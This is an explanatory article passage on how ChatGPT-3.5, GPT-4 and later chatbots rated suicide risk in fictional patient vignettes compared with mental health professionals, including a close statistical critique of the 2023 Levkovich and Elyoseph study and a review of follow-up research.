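# ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and mental health professionals as raters of suicide risk: the 2023 study by Levkovich and Elyoseph

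## What were the chatbots asked to judge, and whose judgements were they compared with?

In *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4*, Levkovich and Elyoseph (2023) found that ChatGPT-3.5 rated a fictional patient as less likely to attempt suicide than mental health professionals did. GPT-4's ratings of her were close to the professionals'.

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. In mid-2023, ChatGPT-3.5 was the free version and GPT-4 the newer, paid one. OpenAI has since replaced both. Inbar Levkovich and Zohar Elyoseph, who work at colleges in northern Israel, published their comparison in the journal JMIR Mental Health in September 2023. A few weeks earlier, their paper *Beyond human expertise* (Elyoseph and Levkovich, 2023) had reported that the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 gave low ratings for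 the risk of a suicide attempt, and they wanted to know whether newer versions did better.

### Risk assessment and gatekeepers

In a suicide risk assessment, a mental health professional tries to estimate how likely a patient is to engage in suicidal behaviour, in order to find people in danger early enough to help them. This is done mostly through conversation. *Using GenAI to train mental health professionals in suicide risk assessment* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians ask directly about the frequency, intensity and content of suicidal thoughts, about plans and earlier attempts, and about the wish to die or to go on living. Most of these questions come from a standard interview, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Clinicians also consider depressive symptoms, recent crises and anything in the patient's life that may protect them.

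Professionals find suicide risk hard to assess because suicidal behaviour is often impulsive, patients differ widely, and training tends to be theoretical. According to Elyoseph and colleagues, trainees at best usually watch a video of an assessment. Many professionals are reluctant to take on suicidal patients, partly because they doubt their own competence.

Elyoseph and Levkovich use the word "gatekeeper" for a person, such as a teacher or a military commander, who is in direct contact with people who may be at risk and can learn to recognise the signs. Gatekeepers spot the risk, form some idea of how serious it is and steer the person towards care, but they do not provide treatment. Prevention programmes train them so that this work is not left to hospital psychiatrists and psychologists alone.

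A chatbot could, in theory, help such people decide. A teacher who is worried about a student and has no specialist to call might type out a description and ask how serious it sounds. If the chatbot underestimates the risk, the teacher may wait when it is dangerous to do so, which is why Levkovich and Elyoseph call underestimation by ChatGPT-3.5 "particularly troubling". The format of their study is much closer to this use than to a clinical interview, because the model received a written description and returned numbers, with no patient to question.

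### The interpersonal theory of suicide

The description varied in two respects, both from the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the American psychologist Thomas Joiner set out in 2005. Van Orden, Witte and colleagues (2010) gave the theory a fuller and more testable form in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide*. Suicide is difficult to predict because only a minority of people who think about it attempt it, and fewer still die by it. The theory therefore separates the desire for suicide from the capability to act on it.

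In Van Orden and colleagues' account, suicidal desire grows out of two states of mind. Perceived burdensomeness combines self-hatred with a person's belief that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Thwarted belongingness is a sense of being cut off from others, which combines loneliness with a lack of relationships in which people care for each other. The two tend to occur together, but a person can have one without the other. The researchers imagine a prison inmate whose wife and children visit every month. He feels that they care about him, but he also believes that his imprisonment strains them more than they can bear and that his death would make their lives easier.

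Either state, if complete, is enough to cause what Van Orden and colleagues call passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without an active desire to end one's life. The active desire arises when both states are present and the person has no hope that they will change. Even then, fear keeps most people from making a serious attempt. The third component is the capability to act, which consists of a reduced fear of death and a greater tolerance of pain. People acquire it through repeated painful or frightening experiences, and earlier attempts have the strongest effect.

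These claims suit an experiment with four versions of one patient: neither factor high, only the first high, only the second high, and both high. A rater who follows the theory should give the most worrying ratings to the version with both high. Elyoseph and Levkovich chose these two factors over others, such as age and gender, because these two are closer to the patient's own experience. The experiment tests how raters respond to the factors, not whether the factors predict attempts. The evidence on prediction is mixed. *Interpersonal theory of suicide: prospective examination*, which followed high-risk psychiatric inpatients for 12 months, found that the theory's three components in combination did not predict attempts.

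The four versions do not vary the patient's capability for suicide. She has no history of suicide attempts in any of them, and nothing else about her fear of death or tolerance of pain changes. Raters therefore have a good deal of information for judging her desire for suicide but much less for judging whether she would act, which is the judgement the study's main result concerns.

### Jane

Raters read a vignette, a short written description of a fictional patient called Jane, and then answered fixed questions. In every version, Jane is 37, single and childless, and lives alone. She lived for a long time with her father, who died two years ago after a severe illness. Her manager has just told her that she will lose her job of ten years because of budget cuts. Her boyfriend of the past year has told her that he no longer loves her and has left. It was her first serious relationship, and she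 had hoped it would lead to marriage. She is tired, sleeps badly, struggles to concentrate and to manage routine tasks, and dreads the future. This shared background does not mention suicidal thoughts or a plan.

Two further paragraphs set the level of each factor. When perceived burdensomeness is low, Jane believes in herself, feels she has something to contribute, and sometimes has people come to her for advice. When it is high, she feels worthless and a burden to those around her, hates herself, and blames herself for the end of the relationship. When thwarted belongingness is low, she has close friends she can confide in and feels lucky to have people who care about her. When it is high, she is lonely and withdrawn, has few close friends or none, and has told nobody how she has felt since the break-up. The 2023 papers sometimes shorten this factor's name to "belongingness", which can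 mislead, because their "high belongingness" still means the more isolated Jane.

The paragraphs closely follow the theory. Jane's feeling that she has no one to turn to in times of trouble is almost word for word one of the statements Van Orden and colleagues use to illustrate thwarted belongingness. The paragraph for high burdensomeness also includes her feeling that "it would be better if she were gone", which is close to what they count as passive suicidal ideation. That version therefore gives raters part of the answer when they estimate how likely Jane is to have suicidal thoughts.

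After each version came six questions, each with an answer from 1 (very slight) to 7 (very high). They form four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the rater judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychache, or intense psychological pain | Jane's level of distress; her level of mental pain | Average of two ratings |
| Suicidal ideation | How likely she is to have suicidal thoughts | One rating |
| Risk of suicide attempt | How likely she is to attempt suicide; how likely she is to make a serious attempt | Average of two ratings |
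| Resilience | Her level of resilience | One rating; a higher number is a better sign |

The most important outcome, attempt risk, is the average of the answers to two questions, one about any suicide attempt and one about a serious attempt. A serious attempt can hardly be more likely than an attempt of any kind, so the second answer should lower the average or leave it unchanged. A rater who answers 4 to the first question and 2 to the second gives Jane a score of 3. The ratings are not probabilities, so a 4, the middle of the scale, does not mean a 50% chance. Because Jane is fictional, nobody can check the ratings against what later happened to her.

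In June and July 2023, Levkovich and Elyoseph put the questions to the May 24 versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model each of the four versions of Jane three times, opening a new browser tab each time to start a fresh conversation. This made 12 runs per model and 24 in all, and each run produced six ratings. A model's mean for any one version of Jane is therefore based on three runs.

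### The professionals

Levkovich and Elyoseph compared the chatbots' answers with what they call the norms of mental health professionals. They tested no clinicians themselves, and took these norms, a set of means and standard deviations, from an experiment with therapists that Levi-Belz and Gamliel (2016) describe in *The effect of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness*. That experiment found that perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness both affected professionals' assessments of a patient on all four outcomes. The vignette and the six questions also come from it, so the chatbots and the professionals answered the same questions about the same woman.

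Each professional probably read only one version of the vignette about Jane. Levi-Belz and Gamliel write in their abstract that they presented participants with "a text vignette" in which each factor was either high or low, which suggests one version per person. The statistics in the later study also suggest this. For attempt risk, Levkovich and Elyoseph report t tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance, with 86 degrees of freedom. In the ordinary form of the test, the degrees of freedom equal the combined size of the two groups minus two. With three chatbot runs in one group, the other would contain about 85 professionals, close to a quarter of the whole sample. If every professional had rated all four versions, there would have been about 380 degrees of freedom.

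The size of that sample is slightly uncertain. Levi-Belz and Gamliel count 388 professionals in their abstract, but the figure in both 2023 papers is 379, with no explanation for the difference. Nine people would hardly change the averages.

Of the 379 mental health professionals, 43 were supervisors and 108 were certified experts, together about 40%. Another 128 were interns, and the remaining 100 either had not yet begun an internship or belonged to professions that do not require one. Fifty-three were graduate students in psychology, 266 had a master's degree and 60 had a PhD. Their average age was 36, and about a fifth were men. Most (84%) were practising at the time, and the others had worked in the field before. They are a fair cross-section of people who work in mental health in Israel, including many near the start of their careers, but they are not a panel of suicide specialists.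 A chatbot that matches their average has matched a group in which fully certified clinicians were the minority.

An average rating also doesn't show that the raters agreed. Elyoseph and Levkovich note that Levi-Belz and Gamliel did not report how closely their raters agreed, so the standard deviations are the only guide to the spread. Other research gives reason to expect a wide spread. In *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015) had 333 clinicians read two vignettes and rate the patient's likelihood of suicide and need for hospital care. The assessments varied widely, and some of the variation in perceived risk was associated with the clinicians' own characteristics, including how religious they were and whether they had a partner.

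To express how far a chatbot stood from the professionals, Levkovich and Elyoseph use the Z score. It is the model's mean minus the professionals' mean, divided by the professionals' standard deviation:

Z = (model's mean − professionals' mean) ÷ professionals' standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the professionals gave a patient an average rating of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a model gave an average of 4. The Z score is (4 − 5) ÷ 2, or −0.5. It is negative because the model's rating was lower than the professionals' average, in this case by half a standard deviation. If the professionals' ratings followed a bell curve, about 31% of them would have rated the patient as low as the model did or lower. A Z score of zero would mean that the model's rating equalled the professionals' average.

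The size of the Z score depends on how much the professionals' ratings varied. If their standard deviation in the example had been 1, a one-point gap would have given a Z score of −1, and only about 16% of them would have rated the patient that low. The same Z score on two outcomes can therefore represent different gaps on the seven-point scale.

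## How far were the ratings from the professionals', and how firm are the figures?

Elyoseph and Levkovich first gave Jane's case to a chatbot between 20 and 30 March 2023. They presented each of the case's four versions three times to the March 14 release of ChatGPT-3.5. For three of the versions, the model's score for attempt risk was 1.5 every time. If the two answers behind that score were whole numbers, they must have been a 1 and a 2, close to the bottom of the scale. The score was higher only for the version in which perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness were both high.

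The model also rated suicidal ideation at exactly 4 and psychache at exactly 6 in all three of those versions. The professionals' average rating of attempt risk rose when either factor was high, and was highest when both were. Elyoseph and Levkovich concluded that the two factors affected the model's rating of attempt risk only in combination, and then only a little.

Levkovich and Elyoseph also converted each score into a percentile, the share of professionals who would have rated Jane that low or lower if their ratings followed a bell curve. For attempt risk, the model's rating was at the 22nd percentile when neither thwarted belongingness nor perceived burdensomeness was high, the 13th when only thwarted belongingness was high, the 9th when only perceived burdensomeness was high, and the 5th when both were. Based on these results, they advised against using ChatGPT to assess suicide risk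 and recommended that it direct people who ask about suicide to treatment or other help.

### Attempt risk in the second study

Levkovich and Elyoseph repeated the test that summer with the May releases of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These were the average ratings for attempt risk:

| Rater | Neither factor high | Only thwarted belongingness high | Only perceived burdensomeness high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
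| Professionals | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (May) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

GPT-4 stayed within 0.4 points of the professionals throughout. ChatGPT-3.5 was below them in every version, by between 0.7 and 1.3 points.

When both factors were high, the professionals' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the Z score for ChatGPT-3.5 is:

Z = (2.8 − 4.1) ÷ 1.2 = −1.08

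About one professional in seven would have given a rating that low. The same calculation gives −0.80 when neither factor was high, −0.54 when only thwarted belongingness was, and −0.92 when only perceived burdensomeness was. The four scores average −0.83, the figure Levkovich and Elyoseph report. GPT-4's Z scores, in the order of the table, are −0.30, +0.08, +0.33 and −0.08, which average +0.01.

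An average so close to zero makes GPT-4 seem closer to the professionals than it was, because its ratings above theirs cancel out its ratings below. Levkovich and Elyoseph also give the average gap regardless of direction, which is 0.17 of a standard deviation. That is still small, about a fifth of the gap for ChatGPT-3.5.

GPT-4 also weighted burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness slightly differently from the professionals. High burdensomeness alone raised its rating by 1.5 points, against 0.8 for the professionals. Adding high thwarted belongingness raised it by another 0.5, against 1.0. The professionals' ratings are therefore closer to the interpersonal theory, in which the combination of the two states is especially dangerous. With so few runs, though, the difference may be due to chance.

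ChatGPT-3.5's ratings were closer to the professionals' than in March, when its average Z score was −1.21. Unlike in March, the ratings also changed when only one factor did.

### Suicidal ideation, psychache and resilience

GPT-4 was clearly the closer model on attempt risk, but on no other outcome. The table gives the average Z scores for all four.

| Outcome | GPT-4 | ChatGPT-3.5 (May) |
|---|---|---|
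| Risk of suicide attempt | +0.01 | −0.83 |
| Suicidal ideation | +0.47 | −0.04 |
| Psychache | +1.00 | +0.38 |
| Resilience | −0.89 | −0.90 |

On suicidal ideation, GPT-4 gave higher ratings than the professionals in all four versions. ChatGPT-3.5's average difference was only −0.04, again partly because differences in opposite directions cancelled out, with two of its ratings above the professionals' and two below. Ignoring direction, its average difference was 0.31, still smaller than GPT-4's 0.47.

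In the abstract, however, Levkovich and Elyoseph write that GPT-4 "appears to be more precise" in recognising suicidal ideation. If precision means agreement with the professionals, their own figures show the opposite. The statement could be true if the professionals had underestimated Jane's suicidal thoughts and GPT-4 had not. In their discussion, Levkovich and Elyoseph write that they do not know whether the model's ratings were too high or the professionals' too low. In the first paper, they had accepted that ChatGPT's assessments might in theory be more precise, but argued that clinicians should put human life first and treat those assessments as unprofessional until better evidence arrived. Neither study could determine which ratings were wrong, so the data do not support the claim that GPT-4 is more precise.

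*The impact of history of depression and access to weapons*, a 2024 follow-up with a similar method, nevertheless repeats the claim of GPT-4's "increased precision in recognizing suicidal ideation" as an encouraging finding. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* (2025) correctly reports that ChatGPT-3.5's ratings of suicidal ideation were similar to the professionals' and GPT-4's were higher.

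On average, GPT-4 rated psychache about 0.65 points above the professionals and ideation about 0.6 points above them, but its average Z scores were +1.00 and +0.47. The Z score is larger for psychache because the professionals differed less about how much pain Jane was in. They also rated her pain near the top of the scale, between 5.5 and 6.2, which left GPT-4 little room to go higher. When both factors were high, GPT-4 gave the maximum of 7 every time.

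The two models' ratings of resilience were almost identical and lower than the professionals' in every version. Levkovich and Elyoseph suggest that this is because resilience is hard to define and experienced clinicians weigh many personal and social circumstances when they judge it. The study did not test this explanation, and its question about Jane's "level of resilience" did not define the term.

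When both factors were high, ChatGPT-3.5 rated Jane's risk of attempting suicide at 2.8, against the professionals' 4.1, even though it rated her pain slightly higher than they did, her resilience much lower, and her likelihood of suicidal thoughts at 5.7 against their 5.4. The disagreement was about how likely a woman in this condition is to act on her thoughts, which the vignette gives raters the least information about.

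### The 5th percentile and other inconsistencies

The first paper places the model's rating for the most severe case at the 5th percentile, which doesn't match the averages printed beside it. Elyoseph and Levkovich give the model's mean as 2.70 and the professionals' as 4.08, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Those numbers give a Z score of −1.17, or about the 12th percentile, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The error matters because both papers stress that the March release underestimated attempt risk most when both factors were high. If the mean of 2.70 is correct, the largest gap was in the version with only burdensomeness high, where the Z score was −1.34.

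Recalculation suggests that the misprint is in the mean, which should have been 2.17 rather than 2.70. A mean of 2.17 gives a Z score of −1.62, which corresponds to the 5th percentile. It also gives the t value reported for this comparison, 6.36, whereas 2.70 gives about 4.6, and it gives the March average of −1.21 in the second paper, whereas 2.70 gives −1.10. Six whole-number answers can average 2.17, if they add up to 13, but they cannot average 2.70. The second paper's table also has 2.7, presumably because the researchers copied the mean from the first. Only their raw data could settle the matter, but the percentile is probably right, and so is the claim that the March release fell furthest short in the most severe case.

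The same claim holds for the May release of ChatGPT-3.5, but by a small margin. Its shortfall was 1.3 points when both factors were high and 1.1 when only burdensomeness was high. Changing a single answer by one point would move one of these averages by 0.17, which is most of the difference between them.

Reviewers have applied the 5th percentile figure too broadly. Levkovich and Omar (2024), in *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, apply it to the model's risk ratings in general, although the ratings of attempt risk ranged from the 5th to the 22nd percentile. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, write that ChatGPT ranked "high-risk cases" at the 5th percentile. There was only one such case, the fourth version of Jane, which the model rated three times. Omar, Soffer and colleagues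 (2024), in *Applications of large language models in psychiatry*, confuse the two original papers in their text and credit the comparison with GPT-4 to the first.

The second paper also makes a smaller error in its text, where it reports that the March release had an average Z score of −0.17 on psychache, with percentiles from 22 to 62. These are the figures for suicidal ideation, which appear again a paragraph later. The means and standard deviations in the first paper give about +0.32 for psychache, so the March release rated Jane's pain a little above the professionals' average, not below it.

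The two papers also give different figures for the professionals' average resilience ratings in the two mixed versions. The first gives 4.49 when only burdensomeness is high and 4.20 when only thwarted belongingness is, and the second reverses these numbers. The models' average Z scores are almost the same either way. GPT-4's, for example, is −0.89 with one arrangement and −0.88 with the other. None of these inconsistencies affects the main comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT-3.5 on attempt risk.

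### What three runs on one patient can show

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it generates text partly at random. Repeating a vignette three times gives a rough idea of this variation, but not of how the model would rate a different patient. The twelve runs per model covered only four closely related vignettes about one woman. The six answers in each average for attempt risk are also not independent, because the model gave two in each of three conversations.

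The answers sometimes varied widely. GPT-4 came closest to the professionals in the version where only thwarted belongingness was high, averaging 3.0 to their 2.9. Its answers to that version had a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 1.3 among the professionals. With answers that scattered, its average could easily have been half a point higher or lower.

Levkovich and Elyoseph cite t tests to support their finding that GPT-4 resembled the professionals. None showed a significant difference, with P values between .56 and .9. A P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. A high value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially when there are few observations.

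The published t values fit a comparison of three runs with about 85 professionals. With those numbers, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance gap between the two averages, is about 0.59 times the standard deviation, since √(1/3 + 1/85) ≈ 0.59. For the version with both factors high, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points either way. GPT-4's rating was 0.1 points below the professionals' average, so the test could not rule out a true gap between 1.5 points below and 1.3 above. That range includes the 1.3-point shortfall of ChatGPT-3.5 in the same version, which Levkovich and Elyoseph call troubling.

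To show that GPT-4 and the professionals gave equivalent ratings, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how big a gap would matter, such as half a point. They would then have needed enough GPT-4 runs and enough professionals to show that the true gap was smaller.

Levkovich and Elyoseph also write that ChatGPT-3.5's ratings of attempt risk were "significantly lower" than the professionals', but they report no test for the May release. The test they used for GPT-4, applied to their averages, gives t values of about 1.4, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9 for the four versions, all below the 1.99 needed for significance.

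In the first paper, Elyoseph and Levkovich reported t values as high as 12.34, much larger than those in the second paper for gaps of similar size, mostly because the two papers used different forms of the test. When neither factor was high, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 1.5 in both March and May, and both papers used the same professionals' ratings. The first paper reports a t value of 6.89 for that gap, while the form used in the second gives about 1.4. The first calculation uses the model's own spread, which was zero because its three March scores were identical, so it treats the model's average as known exactly. The second pools the two spreads, which in effect assumes that three runs of a chatbot vary as much as three clinicians would. Neither assumption describes a language model well.

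ChatGPT-3.5's consistency is a better reason to believe that it rated Jane's risk of a suicide attempt too low by the professionals' standard. Its ratings were lower than theirs in all four versions of her case in March, and again in all four in May. GPT-4 has no comparable second set of results. Its averages are the best available estimate of how it rated Jane that summer, and they were plainly higher than ChatGPT-3.5's, but the study does not establish that GPT-4 rated her as professionals do.

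Neither paper lists the small number of runs as a limitation. The researchers do acknowledge that all their results are based on one woman, whose condition was fairly stable, who had never attempted suicide and whose age group is not typically at high risk. They recommend vignettes about men, who die by suicide more often, and about adolescents, older people and psychiatric patients. In their 2024 review, Levkovich and Omar rated this kind of patient selection as having a high risk of bias.

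Levkovich and Elyoseph also acknowledge that all the professionals worked in Israel and that clinicians elsewhere might judge Jane differently. They took the norms from a published article, so they could not compare the two groups in more detail. They note that building the cases around a single theory may have narrowed their findings. They also warn that chatbots change too quickly for results from one release to hold for long, and they call for repeated tests with other models and a wider range of patients.

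## Have later studies found the same gap with other cases and newer models?

Later studies have reproduced parts of the 2023 result. ChatGPT-3.5 again gave lower ratings than newer models, both for Jane with new details added and for four fictional veterans. On a set of journal entries, however, a model of the same generation flagged too many people as at risk. In a 2026 test of 15 chatbots, almost all the wrong answers overstated the urgency. No published study seems to have tested a model newer than GPT-4 on the original four versions of Jane, so it is unknown how a current model would rate her.

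### Jane with a history of depression, a weapon or earlier attempts

Levkovich and Elyoseph worked with Shiri Shinan-Altman, a social work researcher at Bar-Ilan University, to extend their experiment. For *The impact of history of depression and access to weapons*, they took the version of Jane in which both factors are high and varied whether she has a history of major depression and whether she has access to weapons. They also wrote a male version, John, which brought the total to eight vignettes. The August 2023 versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated each vignette ten times, for 80 runs per model, up from 12 in the first experiment.

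GPT-4's ratings were higher than ChatGPT-3.5's on every question, including a new one about how likely the patient was to die from a suicidal act. With 80 runs per model, chance cannot explain the gap. GPT-4 also responded to both of the added facts, rating Jane's risk as high if she had access to weapons, a history of depression or both, but not if she had neither. A history of depression raised most of ChatGPT-3.5's ratings too, but access to weapons raised only its rating for a suicide attempt, and only slightly. Neither model rated John differently from Jane.

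The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had a "more nuanced understanding" of how these risk factors combine. This is open to some doubt because access to weapons also raised GPT-4's rating of how likely Jane was to have suicidal thoughts. A weapon makes an attempt easier and more dangerous, but it is less obvious why it should make the thoughts more likely. The researchers mention a possible link between owning a weapon and psychological vulnerability, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 raised all its ratings whenever a vignette contained something alarming.

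No clinicians rated these vignettes, so the study cannot show which model was closer to professional judgement. The 2023 norms cannot be used for that comparison either, because the researchers had changed the task. They told the models to answer as a psychologist who specialises in suicide risk assessment would, and used a scale from 0 to 7 instead of 1 to 7.

Shinan-Altman, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024), in *Integrating Previous Suicide Attempts, Gender, and Age Into Suicide Risk Assessment*, varied three other facts about the patient. Previous attempts are the most interesting because they bear on the capability for suicide, which the original vignettes never varied. They affected both models' ratings. GPT-4 also rated men at higher risk, although gender had made no difference to its ratings in the study of weapons and depression. The patient's age didn't affect either model's ratings.

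### Four veterans

Sean Lauderdale and colleagues at the University of Houston–Clear Lake ran the first independent test with new cases. *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* used four vignettes about fictional American veterans. In an earlier study, 42 mental health clinicians had rated the veterans, with 21 to 32 clinicians rating each one. In July 2024, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini each rated every veteran ten times.

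The models also received the table that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to sort patients by risk. It separates acute risk, over the next minutes to days, from chronic risk, which lasts longer. Raters scored each from 1 to 9, then recommended a level of care.

Lauderdale and colleagues pooled the three models' ratings and found errors in both directions. The models rated the acute risk of Bill, the most acute case, at 8.2 on average, against the clinicians' 8.7. They rated Lupe, the least acute, at 7.6, against 5.8. The gaps were 0.63 standard deviations for Bill and 1.31 for Lupe, so the overestimate was about twice as large as the underestimate. Acute risk ratings for the other two veterans did not differ significantly. On chronic risk, the only significant difference was an overestimate for the veteran the clinicians considered least at risk.

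The pooled averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | Average acute risk, four veterans (1–9) | Standard deviation | Average care recommended (1 = hospital, 4 = no further action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 7.05 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| Gemini | 7.85 | 0.92 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 8.73 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

ChatGPT-3.5 again gave the lowest average rating, and its ratings barely varied. If all 40 were whole numbers, its average and standard deviation are possible only with 38 ratings of 7 and two of 8. It gave almost the same rating for a homeless man who had rehearsed his suicide as for a woman whose acute risk the clinicians considered intermediate.

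This also explains the underestimate for Bill. ChatGPT-3.5's average rating for him must have been between 7.0 and 7.2. For the pooled average to reach 8.2, the other two models must have averaged between 8.7 and 8.8, which is what the clinicians gave him, so the shortfall came from ChatGPT-3.5 alone. By the same arithmetic, the other two models averaged 7.8 or 7.9 for Lupe, overestimating her risk by about two points.

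GPT-4o recommended hospital in all 40 runs. That is hard to fault for Bill, but a rater that recommends hospital for everyone doesn't help decide who needs to go. Across the three models, recommendations tracked the ratings of chronic risk and were almost unrelated to those of acute risk, although according to the table given to raters, high acute risk usually calls for admission. Lauderdale and colleagues suggest that question order may be responsible, since the models rated chronic risk immediately before recommending care.

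### Rating too low and failing to tell patients apart

A rater can make two separate errors, scoring patients too high or too low overall and failing to rank them by risk. Suppose clinicians give four patients scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A rater who gives them 1, 3, 5 and 7 scores every patient too low but ranks them correctly, and adding a point to each score would correct the error. If another rater gives all four a 5, the errors average zero, but the scores don't show who is in most danger, and no adjustment to them would reveal it.

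The average Z scores in the 2023 comparison measure only the direction of error, meaning whether ratings tend to be too high or too low. They don't measure discrimination, which is how well ratings separate patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. In May 2023, ChatGPT-3.5's ratings of attempt risk were too low by the professionals' standard, but they rose from the mildest version of Jane's case to the most severe. With the veterans, the main problem was discrimination. A rating of 7 was too low for Bill and too high for Lupe, so calling the model an underestimator would be accurate only for Bill.

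The two kinds of error also need different fixes. If a chatbot ranks patients' risk well but sets its thresholds badly, its developer could recalibrate it. If it gives everyone the same score, it needs better information or a better model.

### Journal entries and crisis-line chats

Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, found that a GPT-3.5 model erred in the opposite direction. The researchers, mostly from the digital health company NeuroFlow, had GPT-4o Mini write journal entries in the voice of patients. Five clinicians rated 125 of the entries as no, low, moderate or high risk. Their consensus rating was moderate or high for 50 entries, which the researchers counted as a decision to intervene.

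GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version sold to developers, flagged at least 92% of those 50 entries, but it also flagged about 40 of the 75 that the clinicians would have left alone. Four newer models caught a similar share of the serious entries with far fewer false alarms, correctly leaving alone between 87% and 92% of the rest. The clinicians chose the same one of the four levels only 56% of the time, so their ratings were not a very firm standard for judging the models.

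*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used real chat histories from a crisis service, which are less tidy than invented entries. They came from 100 girls and young women who had contacted krisenchat, a German service for young people. Four of the service's counsellors, all trained in psychology, checked each history for 16 risk factors on a standard scale. The weighted total placed each person at low, moderate, high or very high risk. The researchers then had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, check for the same 16 risk factors.

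With a bare prompt, the model identified only 6% of the people whom the experts had rated as very high risk (a sensitivity of 0.06). It also rated about half of those above low risk as low. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the sensitivity for very high risk to 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.53), so the model probably still missed most of the people at that level.

The design of the task helps explain why these errors were underestimates. The scale adds up risk factors, so each one the model missed lowered the total. With the bare prompt, it detected a suicide plan in only 4% of the cases where the experts had found one. The software also gave the model only the five passages that seemed most relevant to each question. The young people at very high risk had typically sent several hundred messages, so the model may never have received some of the facts it missed. In other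 cases it did receive them. Thomas and colleagues describe one answer that included both a patient's confirmation of a plan and the conclusion that she had expressed no current suicidal ideation.

The experts agreed well on low risk and less well on the higher levels. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.91 for low risk, 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. The paper reports −0.02 for the total scores behind those levels, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Mixtral was also a small model by 2025 standards, and its results are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

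### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether chatbots overestimate or underestimate risk. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric vignettes, rewritten as messages from a patient or a relative. Suicide was one of several dangers in the set, which also included psychosis and self-neglect. The chatbots had to say whether each person needed routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate help.

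Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. They missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but still advised an assessment within 48 hours in all 23. They did worst on cases that called for an assessment within a week, getting only 20% right, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies but only two of the 28 cases that called for an assessment within a week.

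Weilnhammer and colleagues then examined the direction of the chatbots' errors separately from their ability to tell more urgent cases from less urgent ones. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency, but differed widely in how often they chose the correct level. Most of the disagreement came from where each chatbot set the thresholds between levels. The researchers calculated a correction for each chatbot and tested it on reworded messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved without an increase in missed emergencies. Nobody has yet shown that such a correction works for new patients.

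The clinicians in this study are a weaker benchmark than those in the 2023 comparison. Of the 50 who rated the vignettes, only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and most had no recorded specialty. Two clinicians chose the same level for a vignette 63% of the time on average, compared with 58% for a clinician and a chatbot.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared models with one psychiatrist, who had graded 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. His four levels ranged from a passing mention of suicide to a past or imminent attempt. The last column below shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

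| Model | Same level as the psychiatrist | Within one level | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 86% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 88% | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 88% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | 93% | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 89% | 0.70 |

Newer and larger models had little advantage here. GPT-5.5 did no better than the much older GPT-4o, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Fable 5. But on a separate set of single sentences written by clinicians, GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted kappa, at 0.90. The kind of text seems to matter as much as the model. The psychiatrist also wrote the grading scheme and the prompt, so a high score means that a model agreed closely with one clinician's judgement, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge.

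In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) judged models against people's own ratings of their risk. They built 52 vignettes from the accounts of people who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves. Each person had rated the highest level of risk they believed they had faced. GPT-4 chose the same level as the person in 80% of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 78%. Agreement was lower than for vignettes about violent relationships or substance misuse. The researchers do not report whether the models rated the risk too high or too low when they disagreed with the person. Both models dated from before 2025.

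All of these tests except the one with crisis-line chats used fairly short texts. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested longer ones. They inserted statements with or without suicidal ideation into therapy transcripts and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to tell them apart. The clinicians did equally well at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns, while every family of models got worse. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The task was a yes-or-no judgement about a statement, so it does not show whether a model would underestimate a person's overall risk.

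### Is underestimation systematic?
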